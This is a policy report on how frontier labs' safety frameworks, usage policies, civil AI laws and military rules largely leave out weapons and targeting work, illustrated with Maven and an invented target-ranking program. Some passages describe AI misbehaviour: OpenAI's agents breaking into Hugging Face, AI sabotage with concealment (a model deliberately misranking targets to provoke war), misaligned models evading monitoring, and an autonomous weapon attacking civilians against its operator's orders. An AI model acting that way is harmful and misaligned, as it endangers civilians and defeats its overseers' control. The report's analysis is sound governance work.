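# Defence-technology firms and AI safety frameworks: why weapons work is mostly left out

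## How AI safety rules are organised and who supplies AI to armed forces

AI safety rules are the tests, limits and duties that companies and governments place on artificial intelligence (AI) to prevent serious harm. Most were written for civilian products and the risk that criminals or terrorists might misuse them. Armed forces now use many of the same AI models. They get them from frontier labs, which train the most capable general-purpose models, and from defence-technology firms, whose main business is software, drones or weapons for the military. Frontier labs include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Defence-technology firms include Anduril and Palantir in the United States and Helsing in Germany. Whether a safety rule covers a particular military system depends on who wrote the rule and which company in the supply chain it binds.

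### Four kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | A frontier lab | The lab itself | Mostly the lab; in California, also the state |
| Usage policy | The company that supplies a model | Its customers, through their contracts | The supplier, by refusing or ending service |
| Civil AI law | A legislature | Companies that develop, sell or use AI | Regulators and courts |
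| A military's own rules | A defence ministry | Its own offices and forces; suppliers only through contracts | The ministry |

A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities in a model, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, to tests, safeguards and decisions on release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Publishing one is mostly voluntary. Sixteen companies promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined them later. The index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists those that have not yet published one, including Mistral and Zhipu. The simplest reason the frameworks do not cover weapons makers is that none of the twenty companies is mainly a defence-technology firm. A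 lab can also rewrite its framework at any time. Anthropic's was at version 2.2 in the December 2025 comparison and is now at version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model. In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Brianna Rosen describes how labs have used these policies to limit military uses that no law clearly limits, and she considers contracts a poor substitute for law. A powerful customer can also negotiate these limits away. In January 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) ordered its staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into all AI contracts within 180 days. The clause lets the military use a model for any lawful purpose, even if the supplier's policy prohibits it. Anthropic refused the clause, and its legal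 challenge to the penalty that followed has had mixed results, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The other weakness is that a supplier can only act on breaches it knows about. Palantir's *AIP architecture* describes a system in which customers use the labs' models and the labs retain none of the data that passes through. Any military customer would want this, but it probably also leaves the lab with little evidence if a customer breaks the terms.

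Civil AI laws bind companies whether or not they agree. California's Senate Bill 53, in the text that METR quotes, requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which was previously voluntary. This duty falls on the developer of the frontier model, so a firm does not take it on by building a targeting product on somebody else's model. The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of civilian uses but excludes military ones.

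Armed forces have their own rules. The best-known American example is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a directive on autonomy in weapon systems. It applies to the military departments, the combatant commands and the defence agencies, all of which are parts of the Pentagon. Private companies meet its requirements because the Pentagon will not field their products otherwise. Rosen points out that the directive is internal policy rather than statute, so the Pentagon can change the rules it has to follow.

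### Four layers of supply

A trained model passes through several organisations before it is used in war. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI, examines the chain of models, computing power, applications and deployment, and finds that no single organisation controls all of it. Military AI can usefully be divided into four layers: the lab that trains the model, the integrator that builds it into a product, the military unit that uses the product, and the people affected by that use.

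Until this year, all four could be seen in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for intelligence and targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how they fitted together. Anthropic trained the language model, Claude. Palantir, the integrator, connected Claude to Maven through its Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP). More than 20,000 staff across the US military were using the result in May 2025. CSIS puts the current figure near 80,000, but this is an extrapolation from Palantir's own claim that the number doubles every six months. The people affected include those at or near the more than 1,000 targets that US forces struck with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

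An integrator can replace one lab's model with another's. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told reporters in September 2026 that all work on Maven had moved off Claude months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster, though he had a decision to defend. The product, integrator and users stayed the same, but the safety framework and usage policy behind the model changed because they belong to the lab that makes it.

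Palantir's *Supported LLMs*, a catalogue of language models for AIP, suggests how routine such a change can be. It offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, many of them through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services, which adds another contract between the lab and the armed forces. It shows which models government customers may use at each security level. Customers can also connect their own models.

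Labs also sell directly to the military, in which case they do at least part of the integrator's job. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to bring AI tools onto its classified networks. *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (Valinsky, 2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and the start-up Reflection. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* adds Oracle.

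The pattern extends beyond the United States. NATO has used a version of Maven since 2025, and Britain has a partnership with Palantir worth up to £1.5 billion that covers decision-making and targeting, according to *Palantir* on the German news site heise online. Rosen notes that Anthropic's models reach the British Ministry of Defence mainly through Palantir.

The people affected are in the weakest position because they have no contract with anyone in the chain and will rarely learn which model, if any, contributed to what happened to them. *Who Can Say No?* ranks defence and intelligence systems as the least likely to have a public record and as posing the greatest risk of irreversible harm. The ranking is a judgement rather than a count, but the 2025 contracts fit it. The Intercept, Biddle's outlet, had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to get them, and many of the 400-odd pages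 arrived heavily redacted.

### What a defence-technology firm trains and what it buys

Some defence-technology firms train narrow models, which learn a single task from data about that task. Maven uses such models to find possible targets in drone and satellite video and draw a yellow box around each one. Narrow models are also used in autonomy software for aircraft. In June 2026 the US Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build its first drone wingmen, uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters, while six other companies compete to supply the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). Such software can be built without anything from a frontier lab, in which case the labs' frameworks and usage policies do not apply to it. This part of the market is sizeable. Anduril alone reported $2.2 billion in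 revenue for 2025, according to The Indian Express' *Anduril, Qualcomm partner on new line of US-made laptops*.

Other firms build on a lab's general-purpose model, as Palantir did with Claude. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes a gradual shift in this direction, from narrow computer vision towards broader systems that combine data, support targeting and help plan operations. These products often contain both types of model, for example a narrow one that identifies vehicles and a language model that answers questions about them.

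A middle way has also grown quickly in 2026. A developer may publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download the model, alter it and run it. Palantir (2026) announced in a press release that the weapons maker L3Harris is adapting such open models to its own data. An L3Harris executive claims in the release that the firm's models beat the frontier labs' in its own test environment and cut costs by 95%, but the release gives no data to support this. She also gives a more telling reason for choosing open models, which is that L3Harris keeps its rights over the terms of use.

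The drone company Ondas has set up a business with Palantir's help to do much the same for governments. According to The Vanguard USA's *Ondas and Palantir launch Regna AI for sovereign AI models*, the business's models are meant to run on drones, balloons and command posts and to propose changes to a mission plan for a person to authorise. Once a firm runs an altered model on its own machines, the original developer cannot switch it off, and any safety tests the developer did were on a different version.

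### Office work, decision support and autonomous weapons

Arguments about "military AI" often run together three uses with very different stakes.

Most people in the US military who use a language model probably use it for office work. The Pentagon built its GenAI.mil portal for this work and made it available to more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. Valinsky reports that 1.3 million of them had used it by May 2026. The Pentagon expects the portal's new ChatGPT version to help with unclassified documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration, including travel forms (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The dangers are mostly those of any large office, such as invented facts and leaked information. But ChatGPT and Grok are also available to Maven's users, so an outsider can learn very little about what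 the military does with a model from its name.

A decision-support system recommends targets or actions while a person formally decides. CSIS describes public Pentagon demonstrations of Maven in which the user clicks on a target the AI has detected, compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all on one screen. Language models let the user ask questions in ordinary English and can look for patterns across thousands of detections.

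Maven appears to make targeting much faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. CSIS holds that Maven can bring this speed without any loss of rigour or judgement, but its evidence concerns pace and staffing and includes no error rates. If 20 people handle the work of 2,000, each has far more recommendations to check and may give each decision much less scrutiny.

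The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, but not those that need an operator to approve each target.

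This leaves little separation between decision support and autonomy. Palantir representatives told the defence publisher Janes in May 2026 that parts of the software behind Maven can run almost by themselves, with a person approving the target and the system connecting the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved the target on a phone or tablet. Under the Pentagon's definition, this is still not an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target. Systems below the threshold of autonomy already contribute to strikes in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and Rosen sees a serious gap in how law and policy deal with the harm to civilians.

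### A target-ranking program

In an invented example, a defence-technology firm sells a program that ranks targets to the US Army and the army of an EU member state. The firm trained its own small vision model to pick out vehicles and rocket launchers in drone video. It also licenses a commercial language model from a frontier lab and runs it, unaltered, on each army's classified network. The language model reads the vision model's detections, the latest intelligence reports and the commander's priorities, then lists ten possible targets in order of importance, with two or three sentences of reasons for each. The program cannot fire anything itself. An officer reads the list and either orders a strike on one of the targets or rejects them all.

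Suppose the program ranks a civilian lorry depot first on the list because an old report places rocket launchers there. The program's explanation is fluent, and the officer has four minutes to decide. The lab never saw the list, the firm did not train the language model, and the army did not build the program. Which of the four kinds of rule applies here: the lab's safety framework, the lab's usage policy, a civil AI law, or the army's own rules?

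## What the frontier labs' safety frameworks test for

The lab's safety framework would not catch the mistake about the lorry depot. Labs use their frameworks to test whether a model could help cause a short list of catastrophes, such as a biological attack, and choosing the wrong target in a war is not on the list. Some parts of a framework still apply when an army uses the model, mainly those on theft of the model and AI that acts against its operators.

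### From threat model to release

A framework starts with a threat model, an account of how an AI model's abilities could lead to severe harm, which the lab uses to set a capability threshold. The lab then tests whether the AI model has reached the threshold and, if so, adds safeguards before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out these steps in detail, and its treatment of biological weapons is a good example.

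The main biological threat is terrorism by people outside any government. If a lack of skill holds such people back, a model that supplies the skill makes an attack more likely. OpenAI therefore sets its "High" threshold at giving a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Its "Critical" threshold covers a model that enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new agent, or that can make a biological weapon from start to finish without human help.

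OpenAI's tests follow five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the release of the agent. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might get around refusals. Automated tests come first, and expert testing or laboratory studies may follow. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The company's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees them.

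Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves the choice of tests more open. Anthropic thinks it is too early to specify which tests would show that the risk is under control, so it calls for "a strong argument" that it is. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations to the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow if other companies don't.

### The harms on the lists

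The table covers version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, and version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025. The last column shows what each lab says about governments or armed forces in connection with each harm.

| Lab and harm | Threshold | Test | Main safeguards | Governments and armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training | Capability tests, chosen case by case | Filters on dangerous answers, vetted access, security against theft | None |
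| Anthropic: new chemical or biological weapons | Model replaces scarce world-class specialists for a well-funded team | Capability tests, chosen case by case | The same protections, applied to more uses | None in the current version |
| Anthropic: sabotage by AI | People rely heavily on the AI, which has wide access and some capacity for deceit | Tests of abilities and tendencies | Monitoring and public risk reports | May later apply to AI "deployed within government" |
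| Anthropic: automated research | Model replaces all the lab's researchers, or AI progress doubles in speed | Measured for AI research only | Stronger security, full logs of AI development, alignment audits | Weapons development is a field of concern, as are users with state backing |
| OpenAI: biological and chemical | High: helps a novice make a known threat. Critical: helps an expert make a new one | Questions and tasks on five stages of weapon-making | Security and protection against misuse; a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards | The High threshold concerns "non-state actors" |
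| OpenAI: cybersecurity | High: automates attacks on fairly well-defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems | Automated tests, with expert attacks where needed | As above, plus protection against misaligned models | Military systems are possible victims |
| OpenAI: AI self-improvement | High: equals a good mid-career engineer for every researcher. Critical: fully automates AI research | Automated tests, with expert review where needed | Security; a halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards | None |

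OpenAI is already changing its framework. In July 2026 its own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and soon afterwards OpenAI found signs that a new model, Astra, might reach the Critical cyber threshold. In response, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Constantin (2026) describes this as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The changes announced in August include closer monitoring of models during training, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The changes focus far more on what a model might do on its own than on what a customer might do with it.

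The other large labs have similar lists. METR quotes these thresholds in its December 2025 comparison:

| Lab | Harms covered | Example of a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattack; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Help to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds to expected harm on a severe scale |
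| Meta | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons | Small groups with low or moderate skill can carry out complex laboratory work |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; advanced autonomy | High: helps an expert make a new weapon, or someone with a science degree make a known one |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Numerical scores on set tests |

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all commit to protecting their models against theft, adding deployment safeguards and halting a release if those safeguards fall short. METR reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also say when they would stop developing a model and commit to testing its full abilities. METR does not list either commitment for xAI.

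None of the twelve companies compared includes lawful military use in its threat models. NVIDIA comes closest, because the risks it considers depend partly on a model's intended use and degree of autonomy. Most of the others start from what the model can do, and an ability to rank targets would not raise concern under any of the headings above.

### How governments appear in the frameworks

At least one framework has treated governments as a danger. Anthropic added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could greatly help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop CBRN weapons, according to its framework's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The corresponding threshold now refers to a well-resourced team, with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, and covers only chemical and biological weapons. Even the older wording was limited to weapons of mass destruction,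 so an army using the model to aim ordinary artillery would not have met the threshold.

Anthropic's section on automated research is closer to everyday military work. It lists weapons development, along with energy, robotics and AI itself, as a field in which very fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research, reasoning that models are probably strongest there and that progress is easier to assess. A model could therefore become very good at designing missiles even though no test in the policy targets that ability.

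The same section recommends that labs show that their models would not make it much easier for anyone, even a team backed by a leading state, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic makes no exception for the United States or its allies. But this is a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Most wars, however deadly, would probably not count as catastrophic in this sense.

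OpenAI's framework describes armed forces as potential victims. One danger behind its Critical cyber threshold is that someone acting alone could hack military or industrial systems. The framework also describes the US government as an adviser on nuclear risks, because OpenAI cannot fully study nuclear weapons without classified information.

Both labs have a general exception for trusted customers, which could benefit an army. OpenAI accepts "trust-based access" as a safeguard if the people who receive a model are unlikely to use it for the harm in the threat model. Anthropic lets some trusted users bypass the filters that block dangerous answers. In 2024 plans that it called non-binding, Anthropic said it would judge such users on their trustworthiness and on whether their intended use was beneficial. The second criterion would at least give Anthropic a reason to ask what an army wanted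 the model for.

OpenAI's cyber models show that access can depend on the customer, even when a model has the framework's most dangerous rating, Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra had become the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. In November the company released another model with that rating, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The release was meant to help security researchers fix such flaws before attackers found them.

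A defence ministry would probably pass this kind of vetting more easily than most companies, because its identity is not in doubt, its staff have security clearances and it is not a terrorist group. A lab that follows its framework may therefore loosen a model's safeguards for an army, even though the greater danger of military work seems to call for tightening them.

### The lorry depot under OpenAI's framework

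If OpenAI trained the language model in the target-ranking program, it would have tested before release whether the model could help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model could pass these tests and still be poor at telling a lorry depot from a rocket battery.

The sale to the two armies might prompt a second review. OpenAI reassesses a model if a significant change in how customers can use it makes the earlier reports out of date. Moving the model to a classified network could be such a change, particularly if OpenAI had relied on monitoring to catch misuse and could no longer see what users were doing. But the review would cover the same three harms. OpenAI would consider whether someone in either army might use the model to make a pathogen or attack a power grid, and could reasonably conclude this was unlikely.

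The program falls outside OpenAI's framework at this point because the framework has no threshold for choosing targets. It therefore requires no safeguard against bad recommendations from the model. The framework does not apply to the defence firm's own vision model at all.

OpenAI could add a category for targeting if it wanted to. It tracks a capability if the resulting harm is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Target selection does better against these criteria than its absence suggests:

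- **Plausible.** The depot is an example of how the harm could happen.
- **Measurable.** A tester could give the model a few hundred invented battlefields with known answers and count how often it recommends striking civilians.
- **Severe.** OpenAI sets the bar at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One strike would fall far short. A flaw repeated across a campaign might not, given the pace at which US forces struck targets in Iran.
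- **Net new.** Armies chose wrong targets long before AI. However, OpenAI also counts a harm as new if existing tools could not have produced it at the same scale or cost, and Maven's much smaller targeting cells suggest a large change in both.
- **Immediate or impossible to remedy.** The deaths would be both.

Whether targeting meets the severity criterion is the most doubtful point, and OpenAI might reasonably decide that it doesn't. But the larger obstacle is that the framework's safeguards deal with malicious users and with misaligned models, which cause harm on their own. The officer in the example is not malicious, and the model did what he asked but gave him bad advice because it relied on an old report.

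OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has a much lower threshold for harm. It explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU, and includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A strike on a crowded depot could kill that many people, but it would still fall outside the framework, which currently addresses only cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

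Loss of control is the closest of these categories, because it includes autonomous conduct that would be murder or assault if a person did it. The program fits poorly because it acts only through an officer, who decides whether to strike. Even if it could fire by itself, its conduct might not qualify, since killing in war is often lawful and an honest mistake about a target is not usually murder. An autonomous weapon that attacked civilians against its operator's orders would fit much better.

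### What still applies to a model used by an army

A lab can test a model for dangerous abilities without knowing who will buy it. If Anthropic or OpenAI finds before release that a model helps novices make pathogens, that finding also applies to the Pentagon's copy. The safeguards on that copy may differ because of the exception for trusted customers, but the lab at least knows that the model it is supplying has this ability.

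Protection against theft matters as much in an army as in a company. For its higher thresholds, Anthropic recommends security at roughly the fourth level of a scale devised by the research organisation RAND, a level meant to withstand very capable attackers. If a copy of the model sits on an army's network, the lab depends partly on the army to meet that standard. Anthropic also weakened its own standard in May 2025, when it stopped requiring its main set of protections, known as ASL-3, to guard against sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. It argued that the dangers at that level did not warrant such protection. This may be right for a civilian product, but foreign intelligence services have long tried to recruit people inside armed forces.

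The part of Anthropic's policy most directly relevant to military use concerns sabotage by AI that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that has a moderate ability to pursue goals and conceal what it is doing. Anthropic expects this danger to appear first inside AI companies and perhaps later in government. A program that ranks targets from classified intelligence already meets the first two conditions, or soon could. The policy is meant to prevent a model from deliberately putting the depot at the top of the list to provoke a wider war, but it would not apply if the model had simply relied on an old report, even though the people at the depot would suffer the same harm.

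Testing for sabotage before release is also only part of the protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident showed the danger of relying on isolated test environments alone. The company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings. A classified network that sends no data back to the lab is probably an exception. If so, the lab would lose one of its main ways of detecting a misaligned model where one could do great damage.

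Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. A Pentagon contract would surely count as major, but the officer can only check it against what the policy contains. A contract for targeting software could be consistent with rules on pathogens, sabotage and automated research.

The public would learn little from the resulting paperwork. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its publicly deployed models and the riskier models it uses internally. A model supplied only to a classified customer does not clearly belong to either group. Anthropic may also remove details from the public version because of national security restrictions or its contracts, though it must disclose that it has. Any outside reviewers see a fuller version but may not reveal national security information.

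Competition could weaken these protections further. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model mainly when it has a clear lead or when all its competitors have strong safety measures. Neither provision is specific to armies, but labs face the same pressure in the military market, where integrators can switch models.

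### How surveys and laws inherit the same scope

AI safety researchers often set similar limits. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference survey with contributors from Chinese technology companies and universities in several countries, is unusually explicit about this. It calls military applications an important part of AI safety governance but leaves them out "in keeping with its research focus", without further explanation.

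Without that choice, the survey's definitions would include a good deal of military AI. They count robots and vehicles built on advanced models as frontier AI, and any use or failure of AI that leads to physical injury as an AI incident. The strike on the depot would meet both definitions if a civilian organisation had carried it out. The survey also rates how well 24 countries are prepared for the risks of frontier AI and finds that fewer than 30% have stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The ratings do not cover reporting by those countries' armies.

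METR's comparison has a narrow scope for a simpler reason. It describes what the companies have published, so any gap they share will also appear in the comparison.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, company frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Legislatures can in turn get a lab to address a harm it would otherwise have left out. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its later framework for legal compliance includes harmful manipulation.

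### Should the frameworks cover targeting?

Anthropic says it keeps its policy narrow so that it can concentrate on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. It leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. This is sensible, because a framework that covered every serious harm might address none of them well, and a pandemic could kill far more people than mistaken air strikes.

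Labs also lack the expertise to judge military operations. Their staff can work with biologists to test whether a model helps someone grow a pathogen, but they usually cannot see the intelligence behind a strike or weigh the military value of a bridge. Deaths are also a poor measure of whether a weapon is safe, because a model that works as intended may help an army kill thousands of invading soldiers.

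International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, was designed for these judgements. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid civilian harm that would be excessive relative to the military advantage, and take feasible precautions. It also places responsibility on commanders and states, who can answer for their decisions in ways that a software supplier cannot. On this view, a lab that wrote its own targeting rules would duplicate law that the army understands better.

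These are good reasons for a lab not to decide which strikes are lawful, but much weaker reasons for it not to test whether its model is reliable. In the depot example, the lab could measure how often the model presents an outdated report as current, and how confident it sounds when it does, without assessing the target's military value. It could use invented intelligence reports, so it would need no access to secrets. A commander who has to take precautions needs the same information, and an army may find it harder to get than the company that trained the model would.

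The lack of a measurable threshold is also an unconvincing reason to leave out weapons work. OpenAI includes loss of control and harmful manipulation, even though it describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory" and is still at an early stage with manipulation. The error rate of a program that ranks targets is easier to measure than either risk. Agreeing on an acceptable rate would be harder than measuring it, but labs face that difficulty with every threshold they set.

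OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework partly because it thought many of the problems needed solutions from society as a whole. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agrees that society has to respond but argues that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". The same argument could be made about the laws of war, which give the army duties but do not relieve the lab of responsibility for defects in what it sells.

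A better objection to putting military tests in these frameworks is that labs can easily change the frameworks. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, each approved by the company's own board. A lab could add a test for targeting one year and remove it the next, perhaps because its largest military customer disliked the results.

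## Usage policies and their exceptions for military customers

Usage policies can restrict military uses that safety frameworks leave out. For example, a lab that never tests its model for targeting can still forbid customers to use it that way. A few years ago, the largest AI companies prohibited much military work. OpenAI, Meta and Google relaxed their limits between January 2024 and February 2025. AI companies now rely mostly on general wording, which they interpret themselves, and on exceptions for particular governments.

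### How the wording changed

| Company | Earlier or standard limit | Later wording or exception | Military use permitted today |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No military use | No general ban, but limits on help with weapons | Work that OpenAI does not regard as building a weapon; its 2026 Pentagon contract has broader terms |
| Meta, November 2024 | Llama models not open to US defence users | Llama open to US defence users | Use by the Pentagon and firms that build products for it |
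| Google, February 2025 | No weapons or other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | "Appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | Any military work that Google thinks meets these standards, including weapons |
| Anthropic, page dated March 2026 | Standard policy for all customers | Contracts that relax some limits for selected governments | Foreign intelligence analysis, but not "the design or use of weapons" |

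Google's old AI pledge, published in 2018, ruled out weapons among other applications, but in the same post Google promised to continue working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The pledge's phrase "principal purpose" also left room for general tools. If an army used an ordinary image-recognition service to plan an attack, Google could still argue that the service's main purpose was something else.

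Google deleted the whole list in February 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025). Google's *AI Principles* now call for human oversight and respect for international law, but the 2018 version had already promised human control and ruled out technology whose purpose contravened international law. On weapons, Google removed a specific limit and added very little. The new wording was still in place on 24 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Google AI Principles*, a third-party record of the document.

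Both versions govern what Google itself builds and sells, so neither is strictly a usage policy. An army that uses a Google product in an attack does not break Google's principles, although it may break its contract.

OpenAI's rules do apply to customers. They prohibited all military use when Sarah Shoker joined the company in 2021. She led its geopolitics team for about three years, and colleagues often asked for her feedback on the policy's military provisions. She writes in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* that the wording that replaced the ban in 2024 gave few specifics. *Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* (2024), a forum post on the labs' growing ties with the military, dates the change to January. By December, OpenAI had a partnership with Anduril.

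Meta's change concerned Llama, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Scale AI, which prepares data for training models, used Llama to build Defense Llama. The forum post quotes the developers' claim that they trained Defense Llama on military doctrine, the laws of war and Pentagon policy. They also claimed that it could answer questions about how an enemy would plan an attack on an American base, a use much closer to military operations than the travel forms on GenAI.mil.

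All these changes came before the labs' Pentagon contracts of July 2025. OpenAI could not have signed such a contract under its old ban, and Google would at least have had to explain how it fit its old policy. The timing does not prove that any company changed its policy to win the work.

### How a government exception works

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) is the most detailed public account of an exception. Anthropic may tailor a contract's limits to a government customer's public mission and legal powers if, "in Anthropic's judgment", those limits and the contract's safeguards are enough to address the harms the standard policy is meant to prevent. No regulator or outside panel takes part in the decision.

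Suppose a foreign intelligence agency asks to use Claude to analyse reports from abroad. Anthropic would consider whether the model is suited to this work, whether the law allows the agency to do it, and what safeguards the agency has against misuse and mistakes. It would also consider how much independent, democratic oversight the agency has and how willing it is to keep talking to Anthropic once the work has begun. If Anthropic is satisfied, the contract can permit the analysis. Even then, the agency may not use Claude for weapons, domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation or malicious hacking.

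These exceptions apply only to models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), one level below ASL-3, for which Anthropic's framework has called for stronger protections. This is a rare direct link between a lab's safety framework and its military sales. Read literally, this means an agency cannot get an exception for a model that Anthropic considers dangerous enough to need ASL-3 protections.

Anthropic publishes the criteria but not the contracts, the names of the agencies or the requests it has refused, so outsiders cannot check how it applies the criteria. They might want to check because Claude has had a role in Maven's targeting work, while the page keeps the ban on using Claude for weapons. Anthropic may have regarded that role as intelligence analysis or agreed to terms that differ from the page, but the public cannot know which.

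Other exceptions are less formal. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Microsoft gave the Israeli government several weeks of special support, beyond its commercial contracts, to help rescue hostages. Microsoft (2025) described this support in a statement 19 months after the attack, saying that it had approved some requests and denied others, but it did not explain how it chose between them. The emergency was a good reason to decide quickly, but it does not justify leaving the criteria unexplained afterwards.

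Under exceptions of this kind, the lab might permit its language model in the target-ranking program from the earlier example when the customer is the US Army but refuse it for the EU member state's army, or the reverse. That would be odd, because both armies would be using the same software, equally prone to mistaking an old report for a current one.

Even so, Anthropic's criteria address the mistake about the lorry depot more directly than anything in its safety framework does. A lab that asks whether its model suits the proposed use, and what safeguards exist against mistakes, could discover the problem with old reports before the sale. But Anthropic does not explain how it measures suitability or safeguards, and an agency that only wants intelligence analysis might never mention that the results are used to draw up a list of targets.

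### The drone-swarm trial

In early 2026 the Pentagon was running a $100 million contest for software that would let a commander direct a swarm of drones by voice. OpenAI had partnered with two of the competing defence-technology firms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). OpenAI's technology would turn spoken orders into digital instructions. Two people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the technology would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets.

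Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* describes a document that gives OpenAI's models the same role, on a team led by Applied Intuition. Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026) reported that the team's competitors included Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI.

The trial used models whose weights OpenAI had published. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that their use would need to comply with OpenAI's usage policy, but Shoker points out that whether it does depends on how one reads the policy. For example, a ban on helping to build weapons may or may not cover a model that turns speech into drone commands.

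On a narrow reading, it does not. The model works like a radio operator who types up spoken orders. A commander decides what to attack, other software flies the drones, and the same model could also transcribe spoken instructions in a warehouse. Google's 2018 test would probably have supported this reading, since nobody designed the model mainly to injure people.

A wider reading treats the drones, their weapons and all their software as one system. A commander might say, "Search the ridge, keep away from the school, and wait for my word before you strike." To turn this into instructions, the model has to identify the ridge, mark the school as off limits and make the attack depend on a further order. If it drops the last condition, the swarm may receive an order to strike that nobody gave. The model's mistake could then determine who gets hit, even though the model has no authority over targets.

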